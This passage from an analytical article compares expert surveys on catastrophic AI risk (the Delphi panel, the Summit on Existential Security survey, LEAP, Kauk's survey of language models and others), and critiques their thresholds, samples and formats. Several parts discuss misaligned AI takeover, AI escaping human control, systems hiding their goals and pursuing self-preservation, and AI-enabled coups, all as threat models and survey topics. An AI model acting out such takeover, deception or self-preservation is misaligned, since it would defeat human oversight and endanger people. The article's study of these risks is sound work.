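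The panel's members came from 37 countries, but 79% were from North America or Europe. About 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations, and only nine people at a frontier AI company. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities than skilled forecasters, as they did in the 2022 tournament.

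Panellists rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. Misalignment was rated by 125 people and dangerous capabilities by 120, but environmental harm by only 34. The researchers acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own field. The estimates for any two risks also come from partly different groups, so differences between the estimates may be due to who answered.

### A low threshold for catastrophe

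For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The scale covered ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage in another area, such as a global collapse of democracy.

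One million deaths is far below an existential catastrophe. It is about one person in 8,000, and the COVID-19 pandemic killed several times as many without threatening humanity's long-term future. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 800 times as high. The financial threshold is even further below an existential catastrophe. A cyberattack that cost just over $100 billion and killed nobody would reach the highest level in the Delphi study, but only the lowest of LEAP's thresholds.

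One panellist worked out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that went well overall. Human extinction falls under the same severity level, so a 20% estimate for that level could mostly reflect the risk of extinction or hardly reflect it at all.

The same panellist asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. No category covered it, because "severe" ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" began at $100 billion. The researchers created this gap after a pilot test, when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some risks already do more damage than that every year.

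They list other weaknesses of the scale. The thresholds may not be equivalent, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Panellists may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to count. Sudden harms, such as a cyberattack, may be easier to picture at a catastrophic level than gradual social change. One panellist asked whether to count all harm or only the harm that would not occur without AI.

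### The leading risks

The first set of estimates assumed "business as usual", in which organisations and governments continue what they already do but take no further measures against AI risks. The table gives the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
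| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The figure for misalignment was about 17%, and 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of 10% or more. The intervals show how much the means might change with a different sample of similar experts, not whether the experts are right. They overlap so much that the order of the leading risks is uncertain.

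The five risks in the table are not the five most likely to cause a catastrophe. Misalignment is missing, although its probability was higher than that of false information. So is environmental harm, at 17% according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The researchers ranked risks by average severity, scoring negligible harm as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5. A risk that was certain to do severe harm would score 4, with no chance of catastrophe. A risk with a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of minor harm would score much lower:

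0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6

This ranking therefore favours risks that are almost certain to do a fair amount of damage. The probabilities of catastrophe are more useful for anyone mainly worried about the worst outcomes.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* confuses the two rankings and presents the five as the risks with the highest probabilities. It also reports a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", but the panel's one in five also includes catastrophes that kill nobody.

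### Why the probabilities are not a split

Eighteen risks had a probability of at least 10%, and the other six were above 5%. Even if each risk is given only its minimum, the total is far more than 100%:

18 × 10% + 6 × 5% = 210%

The 24 probabilities therefore cannot be shares of one total. They also do not show how likely it is that at least one catastrophe happens, because that depends on how the risks are related. If they were all independent, the probability of escaping every one would be the product of the probabilities of escaping each:

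P(no catastrophe) = 0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.11

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.11 = 0.89, or about 89%

If instead every catastrophe also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only 21.5%. The 24 estimates are compatible with both this figure and 89%. The chance would be even higher than 89% if one catastrophe made the others less likely.

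The researchers did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn against combining the estimates because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They expect catastrophes to be correlated, which would probably put the combined probability below 89%. But 21.5% is probably too low. The estimates total 210%, which means that, on average, at least 2.1 of the 24 risks would turn catastrophic. If the chance of any catastrophe were only 21.5%, each catastrophe would have to count under nearly ten risks on average (2.1 / 0.215 ≈ 9.8), which seems like a lot for a list that includes scams, toxic content and environmental harm.

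Some catastrophes would still count under several categories. The takeover in the story of the two racing states could fall under misalignment, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is inconsistent about whether the categories overlap. A supplement says the list was designed so that they would not, but a footnote in the main text says that dangerous capabilities and weapons do overlap, and that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon could plausibly belong to both.

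Panellists also counted causes differently. One gave governance failure a 40% probability of catastrophe because it leads directly to other harms, such as unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low probability because other categories already covered the damage it could do. Under the second panellist's rule, the first might have given a much lower figure while expecting the same events.

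The largest risk, dangerous capabilities, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failures, and the panel did not divide the 21.5% it gave this risk among the three. The true ratio of misuse to misalignment could therefore be very different from the one suggested by comparing only the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks with the 17% for misalignment, which would make misuse about 55% of the two.

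One question asked every panellist to choose, from the whole list, up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with only 26.8%, and power centralisation ranked second with 23.5%. This question avoids the problem of different people rating different risks, but its results, like AI Impacts' ratings of concern, are not probabilities.

### Risk with and without mitigation

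In the second scenario, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. The researchers kept the description short because they thought details such as a specific budget would mean little even to experts. They accept that panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

The next table compares the probabilities of catastrophe in the two scenarios. The last column shows how much of the original risk the mitigation removes, rounded to the nearest 5%.

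| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation | Proportion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 40% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 30% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |

The same experts estimated each risk with and without an effort to reduce it, so these falls indicate how much they expected the effort to achieve. A conditional split cannot show this, because a scenario could account for most of the risk and still be nearly impossible to prevent. The experts thought the effort would remove nearly half the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, and about the same proportion for weapons and cyberattacks. This gives no reason to think that one is much easier to reduce than the other.

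Proportional falls are more useful than falls in percentage points, because a risk that starts at 21% has further to fall than one that starts at 8%. The researchers give this as one possible reason why the highest risks fell the most. Two others are that experts consider these risks easier to reduce, or that work on them is already under way. The study cannot separate these explanations, and the researchers did not ask directly how tractable each risk is. We also don't know how much effort the experts imagined for each risk. An expert might have imagined a large programme against bioweapons and a small one against environmental harm, so the table does not show what an extra million dollars would achieve in either field.

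Average severity fell by a similar amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Panellists may have had specific measures in mind for each risk, or they may have lowered all their ratings by about the same amount because the scenario led them to expect an improvement.

The fall for misalignment also does not measure what technical alignment research could achieve. One panellist hoped for better ways to detect AI systems that hide their goals, but expected much of the reduction to come from governance, through slower AI progress and rules that force companies to adopt basic internal security.

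Competitive dynamics had the largest proportional fall in the table. One panellist thought that companies could do some "very easy things" to calm the race, such as forming a jointly owned insurance company through which they would check one another's safety. The panellist was less sure about competition between states.

Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigation. Four are shown in the table at 11% or 12%, and the fifth, inequality and unemployment, was at 11%. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, so PPC Land's description of these five as risks that "no amount of reasonable effort fully fixes" does not set them apart. The researchers use 10% as a convenient reference level and say that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. Misalignment, at 9%, was only two percentage points below power centralisation. Environmental harm was above 10%, but its estimate depends on the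 smallest group of experts in the study.

Axios reports that its five leading risks all stayed above 10%, but competitive dynamics and false information both fell to 7%.

### Responsibility and vulnerability

Panellists also rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible seven types of organisation and person are for addressing each risk and how vulnerable they are to it. Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. People who use AI, and those it affects indirectly, mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility.

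The order was nearly the reverse for vulnerability. Users and other affected people scored 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and developers mostly 3 or 4. Companies that provide computing power or data were among the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks. Panellists considered information, finance and national security the most exposed industries.

The researchers see this as an incentive problem. A developer that delays a release to make it safer bears the cost, while other people get most of the benefit. Airlines and drug companies face similar incentives, but they must meet binding safety standards and can be held liable for harm they cause. The researchers argue that comparable rules for AI are weak or do not exist.

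The responsibility scores combine whether someone ought to act, whether they are able to, and whether they help cause the harm. A developer could score 5 because it is best placed to fix a problem or because it created it. This makes the scores hard to translate into a choice between technical and governance work. Developers and governments can also each do both kinds of work, since developers can delay a release and governments can pay for alignment research. One panellist considered governance actors among those most responsible for reducing misalignment, because only they could calm the race between developers and impose strong safety requirements.

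Some panellists did not blame the developers. One compared AI to a knife and argued that holding the manufacturer responsible for stabbings would eventually lead to blunt knives. Another thought that employers who replace call-centre staff with chatbots, rather than the chatbots' makers, should look after those workers. The researchers attribute most disagreement about responsibility to differing values, which more data would not settle. They think better evidence could settle more of the disagreement about who is vulnerable.

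*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's own summary of the study, says the experts "point to" stronger safeguards, enforceable rules and international coordination. Some panellists called for regulation in their comments, but the researchers did not ask them which measures would work, what they would cost or what side effects they might have. The three recommendations are the researchers' conclusions, and the probabilities alone do not show that these measures would reduce the risks more than others.

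## The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders on where effort should go

The Delphi panel estimated how much harm each AI risk might do but was not asked which risks deserve more work. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on existential risk, put that question to the people due to attend. Most respondents wanted their community to do more about AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI. They leaned slightly towards doing less about misaligned AI takeover.

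These are preferences about where effort should go. The organisers also asked for an overall probability of catastrophe, but did not ask respondents to divide it by cause.

### Who answered

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, runs the summit. The organisers describe the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to make their answers public. The organisers acknowledge that these respondents may think differently from those who refused, which adds a second selection effect to the choice of whom to invite.

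An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the report on the results. The organisers say they checked every claim by hand and found no errors. That gives more reason to trust the figures than the report's emphasis, such as its description of the result on misaligned AI as perhaps the most surprising.

CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, which announced an earlier summit for about 160 people, is the best guide to how CEA chooses its guests. A committee of eight advisers picked some guests for their work and for how useful they might be to other attendees. CEA also asked about 25 people to recommend less well-known members of their networks. If the 2026 summit was a similar size, the 59 respondents were a little over a third of the attendees.

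### An overall risk from any cause

Respondents' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%. The most common answers were in the twenties, but nine people gave 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is higher than the median.

The question did not mention AI. AI probably accounts for most of the risk for most of these respondents, but the 25% also covers nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause and said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The 25% is therefore not directly comparable with the 10% median that AI Impacts found among machine-learning researchers, who were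 asked only about AI.

Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One did not count a future in which people's considered preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another excluded cases where humanity deliberately hands power to a successor species that shares many of its values. A third put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought it might not be bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

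The term "human disempowerment" is especially ambiguous for AI-enabled human takeover. If a dictator uses AI to rule the world permanently, nearly everyone has lost power, but a human is still in charge, so respondents might differ on whether this counts. Their overall estimates may therefore partly leave out the scenario they most wanted people to work on, and nobody can tell by how much.

### More, less or the same

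The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risk should direct more or less resources to each of several risks and fields. The answers ran from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2). These are three of the mean scores:

| Risk or field | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 |
| Better futures work | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

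"Better futures" work is meant to make the future go as well as possible if humanity survives, rather than to make survival more likely. One respondent counted research on how to treat AI systems that could be conscious as part of this work, although digital sentience was a separate item on the list.

On AI-enabled human takeover, 43 of the 59 respondents (73%) chose "more" or "much more". Support was broad but probably not very intense. The mean of +0.78 across 59 people gives a total of about 46 points, and the 43 supporters would have contributed 43 points if they had all chosen "more". Few of them can have chosen "much more" unless a good number of the other 16 respondents wanted less.

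The score for misaligned AI is much closer to neutral. If all 59 people answered, −0.14 is a total of −8 points, so eight people moving up by one step would have brought it to zero. The result could easily be chance. If the answers had a standard deviation of about one point, which is plausible on a five-point scale, the standard error of each mean would be:

1 / √59 ≈ 0.13 points

The score for misaligned AI is then about one standard error below zero, and the score for human takeover is six standard errors above zero. The survey is fairly good evidence that these respondents wanted more work on human takeover, but weak evidence that they wanted less work on misalignment.

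### Shorter and longer timelines

The average for misaligned AI also hides a disagreement. The organisers split respondents by the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. Those who answered 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI takeover, while those who gave a later year leaned substantially towards fewer and account for almost all of the negative score.

The published comments do not explain the difference. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 may think that alignment researchers have too little time and need as much help as possible. Someone who expects it in 2037 may think that AI companies will do much of the work by then, because customers want reliable products. People with shorter timelines also tended to give higher overall risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation.

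Another possible reason is that attendees disagreed about how well alignment is going. In memos written for the summit, some argued that alignment could be solvable and that developers had already dealt with much of the worrying behaviour in recent models. Others thought that current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable. Attendees also disagreed about whether using AI systems to do alignment research is a real strategy or just a hope. Their views on these questions could easily affect how much more alignment work they want, regardless of when they expect AGI.

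The division between shorter and longer timelines is also fragile. The median year was 2033, so at most 29 people were in the group with shorter timelines. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, including physical jobs. Some respondents said this definition pushed their answers later, and one would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. A respondent who expects AI to outperform office workers by 2031, but capable robots to take until 2034, would have been in the group with longer timelines.

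### Advocacy ahead of technical research

In another question, 58 respondents chose up to three of 14 options for the kinds of work they thought most needed significantly more resources. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people.

With 14 options and three choices per respondent, an even spread would have given every option about 21% (3/14). Technical research was therefore somewhat less popular than average, but respondents had no way to say that it should shrink. The results don't distinguish someone who considered it the fourth most urgent field from someone who thought it a waste of money.

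This ranking also does not follow from the risk scores, because one kind of work can address several risks. A respondent who suggested information security, biosecurity and nuclear security thought of them as ways to avoid a takeover. Another wanted to prepare governments and the public to respond well if a serious but survivable AI crisis happened, which could help against a misaligned system or a would-be dictator. A third wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI development and would have given it "much more". A pause is mainly a way to prevent misaligned AI from taking over, so this person may have wanted much more effort against that risk without wanting more alignment research.

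Work on human takeover can also be technical. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve one person or group. It also proposes rules against misuse within AI projects and buying AI for critical government systems from several independent suppliers. A funder acting on the +0.78 could reasonably pay for any of these.

There was broad agreement in the summit memos that the resource the field lacks is talented people, not money. One respondent thought the priority should be experienced people who could start and lead organisations, and said that most existing AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies. If the field is short of such people, a large grant might achieve little until someone is available to spend it well.

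### Neglected risks and large risks

Someone can want fewer resources for a risk and still think it is the largest one. Suppose a person gives misaligned AI takeover a 20% probability and human takeover 5%, and believes that 600 people work on the first and 20 on the second. Moving ten people from the first to the second would shrink the first group by less than 2% and enlarge the second by half. This person could sensibly support the move, and answer "less" on misaligned AI, while thinking that it deserves far more people in total. Superforecasters made a similar distinction in the 2022 tournament when they divided money between AI and nuclear risk.

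Several comments suggest that respondents reasoned this way. One respondent said all the issues were extremely important and needed much more support, and that their answers mainly reflected which seemed most neglected. Outside the survey, *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* also calls extreme power concentration neglected, because relatively few organisations work on it.

Respondents also considered who else would deal with a risk. One wanted the community to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were the most likely to handle it in the near term. The same respondent did not expect those agencies to protect against a permanent authoritarian state, and thought that danger was more likely to come from the agencies themselves. Forethought's analysis partly supports this worry, listing military officials among the people most likely to stage a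 coup with AI, along with heads of state and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

A low score for bioterrorism from this respondent would therefore not show how likely they think an attack is. The score depends on a guess about what governments will do, and the respondent might give a high score instead if a government closed its biosecurity programme.

Another respondent asked for more work on human takeover, partly because politicians and the public may find that risk easier to understand. This is a reason to expect the work to succeed, and it would apply even if the risk were fairly small.

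### Two readings of "the current margin"

A critic called the question "marginal and somewhat confusing" and was not surprised by the lean against misaligned AI. He guessed that some respondents imagined a growing budget and voted for more of nearly everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more money for one risk means less for another, so a consistent respondent must give something a negative score.

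Two people with identical priorities could give different answers if one imagines a growing budget and the other a fixed one. Both might think that human takeover most needs extra effort and that misaligned AI needs it less. The first would answer "much more" (+2) for human takeover and "more" (+1) for misaligned AI. The second would answer "more" (+1) and "less" (−1), so their scores for misaligned AI would have opposite signs.

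Given this ambiguity, the results don't clearly show that the group wanted to cut work on misaligned AI. The order of the two risks is more reliable, because human takeover comes first on both readings. The two means differ by 0.92 points, almost a full step on the scale. Ollie Rodriguez, the organiser who answered the critic's other complaints, did not address this one in his reply. A future survey could ask respondents to divide a fixed sum between the risks, as participants in the 2022 tournament did, and then to say how they would spend an additional sum.

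### The dispute over the sample

The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views. He associated these views with effective altruism and with Constellation and Trajan House, shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. He estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

Rodriguez accepted the description as fair for an event focused on existential risk. Another commenter replied that this missed the point, because other groups that care about existential risk think quite differently. He listed people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners at Pause AI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how societies and many AI systems interact, and people around the AI company Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five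 groups were "decently" represented. The absent groups could well have changed the results, since a campaigner for a pause is unlikely to want less effort against misaligned AI.

The critic's second complaint was that attendees had read the argument for the leading answer before they took the survey. Prominent people had called for more work on AI-enabled human takeover in widely read memos, which the organisers had put high on the reading list. The survey might therefore have measured how persuasive the memos were, or how much status their authors had.

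Rodriguez confirmed that some talks and some of the most popular memos had emphasised this risk, and that some people had answered the survey after reading them. But he thought the influence was smaller than the critic implied. The organisers had picked memos to highlight only at the start, and soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of aligned AI received many votes, while some that the organisers had highlighted received fewer. He also said disagreements over resources were one reason for running the survey, so many attendees would already have had opinions. He thought many had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though he did not have complete data.

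The votes do not show whether the memos persuaded readers, because a memo could also be popular with people who already agreed with it. If the organisers recorded when each person answered, they could compare early responses with late ones. Similar scores for human takeover in both groups would be evidence against a large effect from the memos, although some attendees would have heard the same arguments from the same people months earlier.

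The critic also disliked the description of the results as what "leaders and key thinkers" agree on. A second commenter had a similar concern. He would call only a few people in each intellectual group leaders of its thinking, and he argued that any gathering as large as the summit averages their views with those of many less influential people. He thought a better test was whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the prevailing opinion from each group, and he expected the summit to do moderately well on it. CEA's announcement of the 2023 summit supports his doubt about the label, because it says that CEA was not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work and wanted a mix of people who could form useful connections.

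Rodriguez answered that the report's areas of consensus at least roughly matched the survey data and the memos. His own main conclusion from the survey was that leaders and key thinkers hold a wide range of views.

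## Where the surveys agree and why their splits differ

The table compares the six surveys and survey series. A dash means that the survey has no figure for that kind of AI catastrophe.

| Survey | Respondents and date | Outcome and deadline | Do categories overlap? | Answer format | Misaligned AI | Misuse | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-scenario survey | 75 safety and governance researchers, August 2020 | AI existential catastrophe, no deadline | Partly | Shares of 100% | 50% | 10–12.5% | 10–12.5% |
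| Bensinger's survey | 44 people working on long-term AI risk, May 2021 | Drastic loss of the future's value, no deadline | Yes | Two separate probabilities | 30% | – | – |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | Machine-learning researchers, 2023 edition | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Yes | One probability per person | 10% | – | – |
| 2022 tournament and LEAP | Experts and superforecasters, 2022 and May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Yes | Separate probabilities | – | – | – |
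| Delphi study | 272 AI risk specialists, September–November 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm, by late 2030 | Yes | A separate rating for each risk | about 17% | 21% | – |
| Summit survey | 59 attendees, February 2026 | None (where effort should go) | Partly | Score from −2 to +2 | −0.14 | +0.78 | – |

The first three rows give medians, and the 50% is the combined share of the three AI takeover scenarios. The Delphi figures are mean probabilities, and the one for misuse covers weapons and cyberattacks. The Summit figures are mean scores, and the one for misuse is for AI-enabled human takeover. The forecasters' row has no figures because the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophes as a whole. Its 2022 question about nuclear war included wars in which AI played no part.

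Only the survey by Clarke and colleagues has a figure in every column, and only its figures are shares of one total.

### What recurs

Safety researchers do not agree on a single scenario. In the five-scenario survey, no named scenario had a median share above 12.5%, and although the averages were nearly equal, individual respondents held strong and conflicting views. But the low medians depend on how finely the survey divided AI takeover. If the three takeover scenarios had been combined into one option, its median would have been 50%, at least four times the median for war or misuse.

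The claim rests mainly on 75 people's answers from 2020, and the rest of the table adds little support. Bensinger's respondents disagreed enormously about how likely a catastrophe from misaligned AI is, but he did not ask what form it would take. The Summit respondents disagreed about how much effort misaligned AI deserves. The other three rows mostly cover people outside AI safety or specialists in many different AI risks.

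Interviews from 2023 and early 2024 provide a rough check on the surveys, because respondents could describe a catastrophe in their own words. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how it would most likely happen. The most common answer was takeover by a misaligned system. Seven people accepted this scenario to some degree and two rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily disagree, because not every interview covered every topic.

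Some of the alternatives would be hard to place in a questionnaire. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running an economy that barely needs people, who end up in something like a wildlife reserve. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that don't follow social and legal rules would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions, and that the economy might never recover. Nora Belrose put the probability of AI takeover at about 1% and that of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5%. Alex Turner thought an AI system might take over, but only because a person had told it to, so his scenario is misuse by cause and takeover by outcome. Richard Ngo expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur.

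These answers support the claim that safety researchers disagree, but they can't show how common each view is. The interviewer chose people partly for their variety of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available, which probably made belief in takeover scenarios look less common than it was. The interviewer often had to push people to describe anything concrete, so some scenarios may be illustrations more than predictions.

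Respondents also repeatedly gave substantial weight to catastrophes caused by people. War and misuse each had a mean share of at least 15% in the five-scenario survey. The Delphi panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a slightly higher probability than misalignment, and Summit respondents wanted more work on human takeover. The remaining rows have no figures that could support or contradict this.

The three surveys agree less than they appear to, because they measured different things: a share of existential catastrophe, the probability of a much smaller catastrophe, and a preference about effort. They are reasonable evidence against ignoring misuse, but they do not show that it is a bigger existential risk than misaligned AI. In the only survey that measured shares of existential risk, misaligned AI had a much larger share.

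### Outcomes and deadlines

Estimates can vary greatly with the definition of a catastrophe. The Delphi panel put the probability of a catastrophe from misalignment by late 2030 at about 17%. The median LEAP expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe of any kind by 2030 at 1%, even if AI progress is rapid. The deadlines are almost the same, but LEAP's threshold for a catastrophe is far higher.

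The threshold probably doesn't explain the whole gap. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% probability by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying two medians gives only a rough estimate:

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16, or 16% by 2031

That is close to the Delphi panel's 17%, although LEAP required far fewer deaths and included harm from every kind of AI failure. The Delphi study also counted damage that is hard to measure, such as a collapse of democracy, which may have raised its estimate. The Delphi panellists were probably also more worried than the LEAP experts, since they rated only the risks they specialised in.

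Deadlines affect the split as well as the total. People can already use AI systems to cause harm, whereas an AI takeover would require more capable systems, so a short deadline should raise misuse's share. In the Delphi study, which covered the next five years, misuse was slightly above misalignment. In the five-scenario survey, which had no deadline, misaligned AI was far ahead. The two surveys also differ in their thresholds and answer formats, so the deadline can explain only part of the contrast.

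LEAP shows more clearly how the deadline affects the total. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave the same catastrophe a probability ten times as high by 2100 as by 2030. None of the six surveys asked the same people to split the risk at several dates. Doing so would show whether the share for misuse shrinks with later deadlines.

### Who answers

Bensinger and AI Impacts asked fairly similar questions about misaligned AI, each requesting a probability without setting a deadline. The median was 30% among Bensinger's respondents, who worked on long-term AI risk, and 10% among the machine-learning researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Bensinger asked about a drastic loss of value, which is somewhat broader than the extinction or disempowerment AI Impacts asked about, but the choice of respondents probably accounts for much of the difference.

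Recruitment matters even among safety researchers. One of the people who ran the five-scenario survey noted in the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results* that only one of their 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. In Bensinger's survey, five of 27 did. Bensinger added that the five-scenario survey had gone to more groups whose main concern was not advanced AI.

Machine-learning researchers and safety researchers may also have read different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how well they knew various ideas from machine learning and AI safety. Many accounts of AI takeover depend on one of these ideas, "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same intermediate aims, such as preserving themselves.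 Only 21% of the experts knew it well or fairly well. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had *heard* of it, but in the detailed results 37% knew at least a little about it.

Field found two clusters of respondents, those who see AI as a tool that humans can control and those who see it as an agent that may escape control. Among respondents who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool has little reason to fear a takeover, and would presumably attribute more of the risk to misuse or war. One respondent wrote that the most pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically, not AI destroying humanity. But Field did not ask anyone to divide the risk, so this link between familiarity and the split is a guess.

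Familiarity probably explains little by itself. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, or about 5% of the variation (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Field gave each respondent a short text, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news story about AI, and respondents' opinions barely changed.

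The contrast between safety researchers and academics is especially uncertain. Safety researchers disagreed strongly that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, averaging 1.29 on a five-point scale, while academics averaged 2.93. But all the published means for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the survey included only seven of them. Most had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge.

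### One answer or several

In the five-scenario survey, respondents could give misuse a larger share only by taking it from another scenario. A Delphi panellist could raise the probability for weapons without changing the one for misalignment, and because the Delphi risks overlap, a single imagined catastrophe could raise both. The five-scenario survey's 50% for misaligned AI and the Delphi's 17% therefore don't estimate the same thing. Asking about a danger in a separate question can also make it seem more likely, simply because the question names it.

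A question that allows only one answer can make a group look far more united than it is. Suppose ten people each assign 40% of the risk to AI takeover and 20% to each of three other causes. If they report these shares, takeover gets 40%. If they can name only the most likely cause, all ten name takeover, and it gets 100%.

The format can even change which cause comes first. Suppose six of the ten keep those views, while the other four give misuse 70% and every other cause 10%. Takeover wins the vote by six to four, but misuse has the higher average share:

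takeover: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%

misuse: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40%

Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, used the single-answer format in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In November 2026, he asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment. He also asked them to choose the most likely primary cause from four options: rogue AI (systems that people fail to control), an AI race, organisational failures or malicious use. He shuffled the options for each request and repeated every request five times. At the models' default settings, 88% of the answers were rogue AI, 10% were an AI race, 1% were organisational failures and almost none were malicious use.

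These percentages are a poor guide to how the models would have divided the risk. A model that ranks rogue AI as the most likely of four causes must give it a share of at least 25%. If every such model had given it exactly 25%, and the other models nothing, the average share would have been only 22% (0.88 × 25%). The average would have been almost 94% if the models that chose rogue AI had given it 100% and the others just under 50%. Malicious use could have had an average share of almost 50% without being any model's first choice.

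Splitting a cause into several options can also change which cause ranks first. A respondent might give three kinds of AI takeover 17% each, war 25% and misuse 24%. Takeover has 51% in total, but if the survey lists the three kinds separately, this person's first choice is war. Kauk avoided this problem for rogue AI by giving it a single option. But his description of an AI race included people handing over control to AI systems under competitive pressure, which other surveys might count as takeover. The outcome he asked about may also have made respondents less likely to choose malicious use, because a dictatorship that relies on AI may not count as disempowerment of the human species.

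Kauk warns that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably echo what people have published. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The models' probabilities also varied much less than those AI researchers gave on the same question. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. The 241 models were trained on much of the same text, so the 88% may mostly reflect how much people have written about AI escaping human control.

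A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand. Only 3.4% of these answers mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use and 9.9% mentioned other misuse (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

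Karanam considers this a corrective to media hype about extinction. The result is good evidence that extinction is not most AI researchers' first worry, but it does not show what they think would cause an existential catastrophe. The question did not ask them to imagine one, and someone who worries most about losing their job could still name rogue AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The percentages are also not shares of risk. They add up to about 137% across all 50 topics, so the team must have counted some answers under more than one topic.

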